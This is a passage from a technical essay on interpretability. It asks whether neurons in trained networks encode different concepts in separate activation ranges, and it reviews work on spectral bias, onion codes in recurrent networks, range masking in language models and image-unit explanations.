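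The exclusive-or neuron shows how this can trap training. Let the neuron compute s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a fixed readout of s − 2 · ReLU(s − 1), which works when both weights are 1. Here is one step from two different starting points, again with a step size of 0.1:

| | Both weights start at 0.4 | Both weights start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for one 1 (should be 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Resulting change in that input's weight | +0.06 | +0.04 |
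| Sum s for two 1s | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Output for two 1s (should be 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Resulting change in each weight | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Weights after the step | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The input with two 1s has the same error in both columns, but it pushes the weights down in one column and up in the other. After many steps, the weights that started at 0.6 reach 1. Those that started at 0.4 settle at 1/3, where the output is 1/3 for a single 1 and 2/3 for two 1s, so it is highest for the input where it should be 0. Training the readout's weights as well would not help. At this point s never exceeds 2/3, so ReLU(s − 1) is 0 for every input and its weight gets no gradient, and the readout's other weight already has its best value.

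A real network has many neurons with different starting weights, and some of them will start on the right side. The example therefore shows only that training can miss a range code.

Wu (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions*, studies the problem more generally. A neuron computes σ(w · x), and gradient descent has to find the weights w* of a target neuron with the same function σ. A neuron followed by a fixed peaked readout has this form, with σ describing the two together. Write u for w · x, u* for w* · x and R for the average error. Then:

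∇R(w) · (w − w*) = E[(σ(u) − σ(u*)) · σ′(u) · (u − u*)]

If σ never decreases, the first and last factors can't have opposite signs and the slope σ′ is never negative. The whole expression is then at least 0, so a small enough step never takes the weights further from the target. If σ has a peak, the expression can be negative. In the left column of the table, the input with two 1s has u = 0.8 and u* = 2, so the product is 0.8 · 1 · (−1.2) = −0.96, and the step moves the weights away from the target.

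Gradient descent can still learn some neurons whose σ falls over part of its range. Wu proves this for GELU and SiLU, which dip slightly below zero, because their rising part dominates. With normally distributed inputs, training very probably succeeds if the linear component of σ, E[zσ(z)] for a standard normal z, is large enough. Wu also constructs a function with no linear component for which training ends in a bad solution about half the time.

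For the readout z − 2 · ReLU(z − c), which peaks at z = c, the linear component is the share of inputs below the peak minus the share above it. It is 0 when the peak is at the average input and about 0.68 when the peak is one standard deviation higher. By this measure, training should find a range more easily when few inputs lie beyond it.

Responses with many peaks are much harder to learn. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) explains that, for a periodic response with d normally distributed inputs, the gradient is almost the same whatever the target weights are, because its variance across possible targets shrinks like e^(−d). Learning whether the number of 1s is odd is similarly hard if the network must also discover which inputs to count, because the effort that gradient methods need grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

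### Slow waves first

Researchers have also measured which functions of a single number a network learns first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to read a number between 0 and 1 and output a sum of ten sine waves. The waves had frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, where frequency is the number of full cycles a wave completes between 0 and 1. They trained the network for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced inputs.

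The network matched the low frequencies first, even when the wave with frequency 50 was ten times as tall as the one with frequency 5. Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency spectral bias. One reason they give for it is that high frequencies require large weights, which gradient descent can only build up gradually. When they changed the trained weights at random, the fit also got worse mostly at high frequencies. The experiment can serve as a model of how later layers learn to respond to a neuron, with the neuron's activation as the input.

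Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out how much longer high frequencies take. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, the error splits into independent components, and after t steps each has shrunk by a factor of:

(1 − ηλ)^t

Here η is the step size and λ determines how fast the network learns that component. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, λ falls roughly as 1/k² for frequency k, so the training time grows as k². Their measured exponents ranged from 1.94 to 2.15 across four kinds of network, one with ten hidden layers. In one demonstration, a network matched a wave of frequency 4 after 50 passes through the data, but took about 22,000 passes to match the sum of that wave and one of frequency 14. That ratio is far larger than the factor of 12 that the k² rule would give.

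*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar decomposition for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. According to the overview *Spectral methods* (2026), this type of analysis explains the bias only in certain situations, but the bias appears much more widely. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found it in modern image classifiers, which learned higher frequencies for more varied classes. *FreIE* (2025) reports it in linear and nonlinear models of time series, where changing the activation function did not help. In networks that turn one number into another, however, the sharp bends of ReLU weaken the bias, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026).

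For a range code, the frequency is roughly the number of ranges in which a readout has to respond. The recipe detector rises and falls once, so its frequency is about 1, and spectral bias should hardly delay it. By the k² rule, a readout that responds in ten ranges would take about 100 times as long to learn. If ten on/off features share one number, the feature in the last binary place is on in 512 separate ranges, so its readout would take about 260,000 times as long. These figures are rough, but they agree with the other evidence that a code with many ranges is much harder to learn than one with two or three.

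Even for the recipe neuron, the order of learning could matter. The readout will probably learn any overall rise or fall in its target before the hump. If another neuron meanwhile begins to separate recipes with a simple cut-off, little error will be left for the hump to reduce.

The bias also depends on how the input is represented. Rahaman and colleagues repeated their experiment, but turned each input number into a position on a flower-shaped curve and gave the network the position's two coordinates. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned high frequencies. With 20 petals, a network could classify points almost perfectly by the sign of a wave with frequency 200, which puts each class in about 200 separate ranges along the curve. It could do this because the coordinates already rose and fell many times along it. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*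 (2026) describes a related effect, in which a network learns frequencies near some value before lower ones if its input features are already centred on that value.

A single neuron's activation only moves the residual stream along a straight line. Spectral bias therefore applies most strongly to a one-neuron code, unless intervening layers have already transformed the signal nonlinearly.

### Squeezing data through one unit

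Autoencoders offer a more direct test, because training has to find both halves of the code. The encoder compresses each input, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the compressed version. If the middle layer has only one unit, the compressed version is a single number. *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (2026), which analyzes shallow autoencoders of this kind, points out that the halves also affect each other during training, because a change to the encoder alters the number that every decoder unit receives, and a change to the decoder alters the direction in which the encoder should move.

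*Geometric Understanding of Deep Learning* (2018) used points on a spiral to train an autoencoder with one middle unit. When the spiral was short, the encoder unrolled it into a straight line, and the decoder redrew it accurately. The horizontal position moves from one side to the other and back with every full turn of a spiral, so the decoder's horizontal output has to rise and fall as the middle unit's value grows. Training can thus find a non-monotonic readout of one unit, but the same architecture failed when the spiral was longer than a certain length.

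Even a circle, which has only one turn, is hard to fit on a line, because it has to break somewhere, and the neighbouring points on either side of the break end up at opposite ends of the scale. In principle, the break could fall between two training points without affecting any of them. But *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) found that networks trained on 1,000 points always left a wider gap, in which they reconstructed several training points badly. Changing the architecture and training settings did not remove the gap. This supports Elhage and colleagues' doubts about codes that require sharp jumps.

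In both cases, the unit stores a single ordered quantity, the position along a curve. To store two independent quantities, such as a point's position in a square, the decoder's output has to wind back and forth until it comes close to every part of the square. The packed code with Z = 3 does this in three passes. Reversing the middle pass would remove the large jumps from the decoder's estimate of y, but the encoder would still need jumps. In an informal note, Smith describes an autoencoder that compressed points in a plane into one number. Its line developed some bends during training but remained far from a curve that fills the plane.

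A second unit usually makes such a convoluted code unnecessary. *Learning the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Trajectories* (2026) trained deep autoencoders on data from a simulated physical system. The data had 64 dimensions but really varied in only two or three. According to the paper, a one-unit middle layer should do poorly on such data, though still much better than the best linear compression to one number. This limitation disappears with two or more units.

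### Layers of an onion

The best-known magnitude code in a trained network appeared without a one-unit bottleneck. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. These networks read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a list of numbers called the hidden state, which had between 48 and 1,024 coordinates in this experiment. While repeating the sequence, a network receives each token it produces as its next input. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

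To find out how the state stored the sequence, Csordás and colleagues edited it after the network had read the input and checked whether the output changed as intended. They first looked for a separate linear subspace (a set of directions) for each position, and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. They then tried the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Their third edit used size instead of direction. To replace one symbol with another at position j, it changed the state h to:

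h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

Each symbol has one learned vector e for all positions. The scale s_j depends only on the position, mostly through an exponential term, and can differ between coordinates (⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate). The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| Size of hidden state | Repeats the sequence perfectly | Edit by position subspace | Edit by pair subspace | Edit by scale |
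|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the edit by scale worked. Its success rate dropped to 21% when Csordás and colleagues prevented it from learning how the scale changes with position.

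They also built a toy model that shows how the code works. The first token enters the memory at full size, and each later one is 0.4 times as large as the one before. The sequence B, A, C becomes:

B + 0.4A + 0.16C

B is the largest part, so the output layer produces B. The network then receives B as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.4A + 0.16C. A is now the largest part, and C will be once A is subtracted. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The scale factor must be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. In the sequence B, A, A, for example, the two copies of A add up to only 0.56. Csordás and colleagues fixed the factor at 0.4 by hand and trained only the symbol vectors and the output layer. The model repeated every test sequence correctly in all five training runs.

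In the real networks, gates control how much of each new input enters the state. In the network with 64 coordinates, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so later tokens entered at smaller scales. In the largest network, different gates closed abruptly at different times, which reserved separate coordinates for each position.

The edit by scale also succeeds in the large networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so on its own it is weak evidence for an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because every network closes its gates in order, which a set of different scales can imitate. The case for an onion code in the small networks depends on the failure of both linear edits, and attempts to read the sequence directly from the state also support it. For the networks with 64 coordinates, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences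 and a small nonlinear network 4%. A new recurrent decoder recovered 98% when it received its own outputs back, but 25% when it did not.

The onion code resembles a range code if we look only at how much of one symbol's vector the memory contains. In the toy model with three positions, the amount of A is 1 if A is only in the first position, 0.4 if it is only in the second and 0.56 if it is in both the second and the third. A is in the second position when the amount is 0.4 or 0.56, not when it is 1 or 1.16, and again when it is 1.4 or 1.56. The meaning of the amount along this single direction therefore depends on the range it falls in. This is why Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

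This code still differs from the recipe neuron's, which uses magnitude to identify the topic itself. Here, the direction of a symbol's vector identifies the symbol, and the magnitude gives only its position in the sequence. The vector can involve every coordinate of the state, and a single coordinate contains a mixture of all the tokens. The readout is different too. The output layer compares symbols and picks the strongest, and the network then subtracts it, so no part of the recurrent network has to detect that a value lies between 0.4 and 0.56. This takes one step per token and produces the tokens in a fixed order, whereas a range detector could pick out recipes at once.

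The code also needs less precision than the toy model suggests. With nine tokens, the toy model's last token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, which is smaller than the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1. The trained networks still learned onion codes easily in bfloat16, perhaps because they could combine many coordinates with different rounding errors.

### When width is scarce

The simplest explanation for the effect of size is that small hidden states have too little room for a linear code. A linear code needs a different direction for each of the 270 combinations of symbol and position. In 48 or 64 coordinates, these directions overlap heavily, and up to nine are active at once. The onion code needs only 30 directions. As the hidden state grows, the networks switch first to linear codes for pairs of tokens and then to separate subspaces for positions.

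But a further experiment by Csordás and colleagues shows that scarcity is only part of the explanation. They trained networks that did not receive their own outputs back while repeating the sequence. Without this feedback a network can't peel off the layers, and none of these networks learned an onion code. Those with 64 coordinates still repeated every sequence perfectly, and the edit by pair subspace succeeded 95% of the time. So a linear solution fits into 64 coordinates, and the networks with feedback learned an onion code at that size because the feedback gave them a convenient way to read it. At 48 coordinates, the networks without feedback did noticeably worse, which shows that room was scarce at that size.

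Later work on small recurrent networks found a different response to scarcity. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, trained networks to reproduce each input after a fixed delay, mostly with two coordinates of memory. With linear updates, each memory rotated and shrank at every step, spiralling towards zero. With ReLU and rarely active inputs, the networks kept memories that were not yet due in directions that had no effect on the output. When there were too many inputs to store, the networks dropped the less important ones.

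These networks therefore used overlapping directions, as the feedforward toy models of Elhage and colleagues did when features were rarely active. The setting did not favour an onion code, because the networks received no feedback from their outputs. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that each feature has its own direction, so their analysis was not designed to look for magnitude codes. Still, their results suggest that networks short of width use superposition when few features are active at once, and use a magnitude code only when the task also makes that code easy to read.

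Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also have to fit many features into a fairly small residual stream, so similar codes could appear there. They did not test this, and they note that an onion code is only good for retrieving items in order or in reverse. A transformer has less use for such a code because attention can look up earlier tokens directly, so the model doesn't have to squeeze a whole sequence into one vector.

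If size matters in transformers as it did in the recurrent networks, magnitude codes are more likely along directions of the residual stream than in the activations of single neurons. Space is scarcer in the stream, because all the layers share it and each feed-forward layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

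## Do concepts fall in separate activation ranges in trained models?

The main evidence that trained language models keep concepts in separate activation ranges comes from Haider and colleagues. They measured how activations vary with the class of a text, then deleted only the activations that fell within one class's range. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer.

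### Bell curves and their overlap

Haider and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, along with Llama-3.2-3B, which classified texts after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The texts came from five labelled datasets: IMDB and SST2 (positive and negative film reviews), Emotions (six feelings), AG-News (world, sports, business, and science and technology news) and DBPedia-14 (fourteen kinds of encyclopedia subject, such as companies). For GPT-2 and Llama, they recorded the stream at the position where the model predicts the label. For Llama, they kept only texts that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy on AG-News starts at 100%.

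For a given coordinate and class, the activations roughly follow a bell curve. Between 91% and nearly 100% of Llama's coordinates passed a loose test of normality, depending on the dataset. Because so many coordinates pass, including ones that hardly distinguish the classes, a bell curve is not evidence that a coordinate encodes the class.

A range code also requires the curves for different classes to be separate. To measure this, Haider and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a random text from one class has a higher activation than a random text from another. It is 50% when the two classes have the same curve and 0% or 100% when their curves don't overlap. An appendix reports the overlap calculated from AUROC for all pairs of classes. Each cell below gives the share of comparisons with less than 25% overlap, followed by the share with more than 75%.

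| Model | DBPedia-14 | Emotions | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% / 4% | 56% / 12% | 52% / 13% |
| GPT-2 | 67% / 9% | 22% / 26% | 23% / 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% / 24% | 4% / 42% | 18% / 28% |

Haider and colleagues call the overlap "minimal" in their abstract. This fits BERT on DBPedia-14, but in Llama on AG-News, 56% of the comparisons have an overlap above one half. In the examples they plot, the coordinates with the largest average activations separate the classes better, though not reliably. For example, two of GPT-2's coordinates rank in the top 5% for every news class, but the class curves separate only partially in one and coincide in the other. GPT-2's first layers barely separate the classes, and distinct curves begin to form around layers 5 and 6.

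The texts that make up the curves seem to change gradually in topic as activation rises, rather than fall into separate groups. On one Llama coordinate, typical science and technology texts are about processor chips. Near the top of that class's range, the texts are about Wi-Fi subscription plans and a phone company's shares, which is close to business news. We would expect this if the coordinate measured something like commercial content. The examples are only illustrative, because Haider and colleagues had a language model pick out the themes and told it where in the range each text lay.

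### Deleting one range at a time

To find out whether the ranges matter to the model, Haider and colleagues built a method called NeuronLens. It starts by ranking the coordinates by their average absolute activation on a target class, and selects the top 30% in Llama or the top 50% in GPT-2 and BERT. For each selected coordinate it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the target class's training texts. The class's range is then:

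[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

Each range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on sports news, giving a range of 1 to 3. Range masking sets the coordinate to zero whenever its value falls in that range, whatever the text is about. It would zero the coordinate for a business text with a value of 2.7, but not for one with a value of 3.4. Whole-neuron masking, the comparison method, sets the selected coordinates to zero on every text.

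Both methods acted on what the paper calls the penultimate layer. A good deletion should make the model fail on the target class without changing its accuracy on the other classes. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model | Dataset | Target class, whole-neuron | Target class, range | Other classes, whole-neuron | Other classes, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
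| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

In every row, the two methods damage the target class about equally, and range masking damages the other classes less. Both methods affect BERT much less. On AG-News, it loses about 27 points on the target class with either method and none on the other classes.

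Range masking also did less harm to Llama's general abilities. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole-neuron masking for AG-News classes, but only to 8.0 with range masking. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 51% with whole-neuron masking and stayed at 53% with range masking.

The pattern also holds for single tokens. When Haider and colleagues targeted Llama's prediction of question marks, accuracy on question marks fell by 94 points with whole-neuron masking and 89 with range masking. The losses on full stops and exclamation marks were 23 and 9 points.

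These are solid results about how to delete a class with less collateral damage. Haider and colleagues also take them as causal evidence that concepts occupy ranges within a neuron, but that conclusion needs more support, because a network that doesn't use which range an activation falls in could produce the same results.

### The same result from a linear code

In range masking, the experimenters' code checks whether an activation lies in the range, so the network doesn't need to. Masking removes nearly all the selected coordinates of a text from the target class, because nearly all of them lie within the ranges, but a text from another class keeps any that lie far from the target's mean. Masking therefore reduces performance less on the other classes, whether later layers use ranges or weighted sums.

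In the earlier example of four topics and two neurons, the network detects each topic by applying a cut-off of 2.5 to a weighted sum, so there is no range code. If weather is the target and the standard deviation is 0.3, weather's ranges are −1.75 to −0.25 on neuron 1 and 1.25 to 2.75 on neuron 2.

| Topic | Typical activations | Weighted sum for the topic | Texts missed, whole-neuron masking | Texts missed, range masking |
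|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | −1, 2 | −a₁ + 2a₂ | 100% | about 99% |
| Chess | −2, −1 | −2a₁ − a₂ | 100% | about 20% |
| Football | 1, −2 | a₁ − 2a₂ | 100% | about 0% |
| Poetry | 2, 1 | 2a₁ + a₂ | 100% | about 0% |

Range masking removes weather almost as thoroughly as whole-neuron masking does, while the other topics lose only about 7% of their texts on average. This purely linear code produces the same pattern as the language models, in a more extreme form.

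Real classes overlap more, and a range of ±2.5 standard deviations is wide. If two classes have the same spread and their means are d standard deviations apart, range masking zeroes this share of the other class's activations:

Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

Range masking deletes 93% of the other class's values when the two classes are one standard deviation apart, 69% at two, and 31% at three. The 69% loss occurs even though the classes are already well separated at two standard deviations, with an AUROC of 92%.

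So range masking should spare the other classes most where the curves overlap least, and Llama's results fit this prediction. On Emotions, 76% of comparisons have more than 50% overlap, and range masking spares the other classes 10 points. The figures are 56% and 18 points on AG-News, and 48% and 25 points on DBPedia-14. On the two film-review datasets, range masking spares the opposite class only 1 or 2 points. A range code would produce the same ordering, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

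Haider and colleagues masked 20% of the coordinates at each of GPT-2's 12 layers and found the best balance between suppressing the target emotion and sparing the others at layer 12, the last. Range masking there lowered the target emotions by 57 points on average and the others by 4.5. But no neurons come after the last layer to respond to a particular range. Only the competition between labels in the softmax could favour a middle range, and it would do so along any direction in the residual stream, not just along single coordinates.

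Range masking was far less selective in the middle of the network, where later neurons could respond to a range. At layer 5, masking an emotion's range caused an average loss of 50 points for that emotion and 57 for the others. The emotions may not yet be distinct at that depth, but the result still leaves the range interpretation without support where it would matter most.

An appendix comes closer to a direct test of a linear code. At layer 14 of Llama, Haider and colleagues steered the model away from a news class by subtracting a multiple of a fixed vector, which was the model's average state on that class minus its average state on the others. They tried averaging over the whole text and using only the last token. The table compares whichever vector removed the class with less damage to the other classes against range masking with a narrower range of ±1 standard deviation.

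| News class | Steering: target / others | Steering: rise in perplexity | Range masking: target / others | Range masking: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8 / 2.5 | 3.8 | 95.0 / 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 98.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 | 97.5 / 33.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 100 / 23.3 | 2.2 | 91.2 / 28.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 98.3 / 3.3 | 1.4 | 88.7 / 39.2 | 0.7 |

For all four classes, moving the state along one direction (steering) removed the class and hurt the other classes less than range masking did. Steering looks somewhat better than it should because the better of two vectors was chosen afterwards, and it raised perplexity more than masking did. Still, if the model kept news classes in ranges of single coordinates, we would have no particular reason to expect a fixed vector to remove them so cleanly.

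When Haider and colleagues deleted the state's whole component along such a vector, perplexity rose by between 900 and 1,070 and the model could no longer name any class. This failure is weak evidence against a linear code, because the deletion also removes whatever all texts share along that direction, which may include some of the stream's giant coordinates.

### Missing controls

A simple control would be to rotate the stream randomly, compute class ranges along the rotated axes, mask there, and rotate back. Range masking should lose most of its advantage if the ranges belong to individual coordinates, but keep most of it if the code is linear, unless the original coordinates separate the classes unusually well. Haider and colleagues report no test with random directions or randomly chosen coordinates.

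Single neurons may not be special in this respect. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) strongly affect the network's behavior and are easier to interpret than neurons.

Another useful control would zero as many values on each text as range masking does, but choose them without regard to the range. Whole-neuron masking zeroes 30% of Llama's coordinates on every text, while range masking zeroes only those whose values fall within their ranges. The perplexity test uses Wikipedia text, but the ranges come from positions where the model was about to name a class, so many of the Wikipedia activations may lie outside them and be left unchanged.

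The choice of coordinates is also a problem, because ranking by absolute size favours coordinates that are large on every text, whether or not they vary with the class. Haider and colleagues also tried ranking coordinates by their weights in a linear classifier trained to tell the classes apart. When they zeroed the top 30% by that ranking, the score on the target emotion fell by 18 points in Llama and 5 in GPT-2, compared with 81 and 74 when they ranked by size. Much of the damage from zeroing by size may come from removing large values that the whole computation relies on. The comparison is imperfect, because a classifier can give a large coordinate a small weight and still depend on it.

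Zero is also an arbitrary replacement, and it can lie far from any value that a coordinate normally takes. When Haider and colleagues instead inserted the coordinate's average over Wikipedia text, the gap between the methods narrowed on two of three datasets. These are Llama's average losses on the other classes:

| Dataset | Zero: whole-neuron / range | Average value: whole-neuron / range |
|---|---|---|
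| AG-News | 66 / 48 | 38 / 33 |
| Emotions | 70 / 59 | 67 / 62 |
| DBPedia-14 | 91 / 66 | 63 / 41 |

Most of the 18-point advantage on AG-News thus depended on using zero. The advantage hardly changed on DBPedia-14, which would make sense if its more distinct classes leave more activations outside the target's range. The difference in perplexity remained large throughout.

Range masking also worked better than removing whole features in sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In the larger dictionary, Haider and colleagues masked 59 features per class. Removing the features entirely lowered the other classes' scores by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2, while removing only the class's range lowered the scores by 9.8 points and raised perplexity by 0.3. They conclude that the features still mix related concepts. That may be true, but removing only part of a feature's range should do less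 harm even if the feature has a single graded meaning. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) has since compared how concepts are distributed over activations in sparse autoencoders and in the models they came from.

Each AG-News article has only one label, which biases the results towards separate ranges. It also means the experiments did not test texts that belong to two classes, where a range code should fail. Every intervention shrank an activation, replaced it with a general average or steered it away from the target class. None set a coordinate to the centre of the sports range on a neutral text to see whether the model would answer "sports", then raised it further to see whether the effect would disappear.

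### Image units in five slices

Research on image networks had already divided activations into ranges. It builds on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which describes a neuron with a short logical formula of concepts. The method marks the parts of each image where the neuron's activation is exceptionally high and looks for the formula whose concepts best cover those parts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* extends this to all of a neuron's nonzero activations. A clustering algorithm splits them into five neighbouring ranges, and a search finds a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

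One unit of the image classifier ResNet18 seems to have a range code, with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Another unit responds to streets across its activation range, in more specific settings as the activation rises.

In this study, the lowest ranges often received vague formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. The researchers also ran their method on untrained networks, a control that Haider and colleagues lacked, and every range received a formula of this kind. They therefore call a range "unspecialized" when it receives one of these default formulas. The table gives the share of unspecialized ranges among 128 units in each of two networks.

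| Network | Range 1 (lowest) | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, layer without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

With ReLU, activations near zero have no particular meaning, and more specific concepts appear at higher activations. Without ReLU, activations can also be negative, so the range with no particular meaning is in the middle of the scale, around zero. Specific concepts then appear towards both ends, and each end has its own meaning.

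The matches between ranges and concepts are also loose. In ResNet18's third range, the best formula covers on average only 33% of the activations in the range, and only 16% of the area that fits the formula has activations in that range. If a range belonged to one concept, and that concept always produced activations in that range, both figures would be near 100%. The researchers also fixed the number of ranges at five in advance, because a finer division mostly repeated the same labels, so the number is not a finding about the units.

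Some of the variety has a spatial cause. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* reports that weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strongest ones. A unit that detects towers could therefore activate weakly on the surrounding sky, and a lower range would be labeled "sky" even if the network only used the unit to find towers. In the paper's preliminary experiments, several ranges affected the network's decisions, but this could also happen if the activation level encoded the degree of a single concept.

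### Overlapping categories in GPT-2 XL

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each of the 6,400 feed-forward neurons in the second layer of GPT-2 XL. They then looked for categories among each neuron's tokens by measuring how similar the tokens' input embeddings were.

The group's earlier work on the first two layers found no separate ranges. Pichat and colleagues summarize it as showing that a neuron's categories overlap across the segments of its activation scale. Tokens with nearly the same activation can be unrelated, and tokens become more alike only towards the top of the scale. A group of tokens that a neuron shares with one of its main input neurons also does not fill an unbroken segment of the scale.

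The 2025 study tested whether the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly belong to several of its categories at once. It defined a category as the tokens that a neuron shares with one of its ten most strongly connected neurons in the previous layer. It then measured each token's average similarity to the neuron's categories. In 78% of 614 neurons, the ten tokens with the highest activations were on average more similar to the categories than the ten with the lowest. The difference was small, at 0.027 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1, and was statistically clear in only 23% of neurons.

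Pichat and colleagues also averaged 612 neurons into one and found that closeness rose steadily with activation, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.85. This looks like a graded code, but averaging could hide a few range codes by smoothing out peaks that occur at different activation levels in different neurons. The lowest of the 100 tokens still had average activations of around 1.4, compared with about 3.0 for the highest, so the study didn't cover activations between zero and about 1.4. The closeness measure may also bias the study toward this result, because a token that belongs to a category matches itself perfectly and the paper doesn't mention excluding that match.

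These findings about overlap conflict less than they seem to. Haider and colleagues used a few broad classes of whole texts and found the clearest separation in late layers, while Pichat and colleagues sorted single tokens in the first two layers of a much deeper model. Both groups found heavy overlap at comparable depths.

The image study and the two language-model studies all found that moderate activations go with different content from the highest ones, so a neuron's top examples give an incomplete picture of what it responds to. In the image units and in GPT-2 XL, the content mostly becomes more specific or more uniform as the activation rises, much as the Titanic neuron narrows from sea voyages in general to one ship. All three studies therefore support some version of the encoding condition, though the activation ranges overlap a good deal, and none establishes the use condition.

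## Does the network use weak, strong and negative activations differently?

Researchers usually test whether a network uses an activation by setting it to zero and measuring how much the output changes. Zeroing only activations of a certain strength or sign shows which parts of the activation range later layers depend on, but not always what those parts do.

### How much of the effect comes from the top

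Most methods for describing a neuron rely on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They used the image classifier ResNet-50 and treated each channel, which produces a map of activations for each image, as a neuron. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how accuracy and prediction error changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they ranked the images by the channel's average activation and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful.

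| Images with the highest activations | Share of the effect, first layer | Share of the effect, last group of layers | Share of the effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A method that uses only the top 100 images, or 0.2%, therefore misses more than 98% of the effect. In the last group of layers, an image in the top 10% matters almost six times as much as one outside it, but there are nine times as many images outside it, so together they account for more of the effect. Some of the spread in the early layers probably comes from the deletion itself. A channel that responds to edges is active somewhere in nearly every photograph, so setting it to zero changes how the network processes nearly all of them.

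A channel's weaker activations sometimes occur on different content from its strongest ones. In ResNet-50, channel 136 in the last group of layers activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals. The later steps could not easily treat these two ranges as separate signals, because the network averages each of these channels over the image and then computes one weighted sum per class. If channel 136 raises the score of a dog breed at a low activation, it raises that score more at a high one. Only the competition between classes in the softmax could favour dogs at intermediate activations. Otherwise the network has to use other channels to distinguish dogs from snow.

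Oikarinen and Weng describe such a channel with a weighted sum of concepts. For channel 136, this would be roughly:

activation ≈ w₁ · P(snow) + w₂ · P(dog), with w₁ larger than w₂

Here P is the probability that the image contains the concept. The predicted activation rises with the probability of each concept, so a dog in the snow should activate the channel more than either alone. Across the last layer, predictions of this kind had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice that of the best earlier method. But when Oikarinen and Weng put the predicted activations into the network, the resulting errors were only 7% smaller than when they used the channel's average for every image, so a few named concepts leave most of what these channels do unexplained.

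### Keeping only the strongest activations

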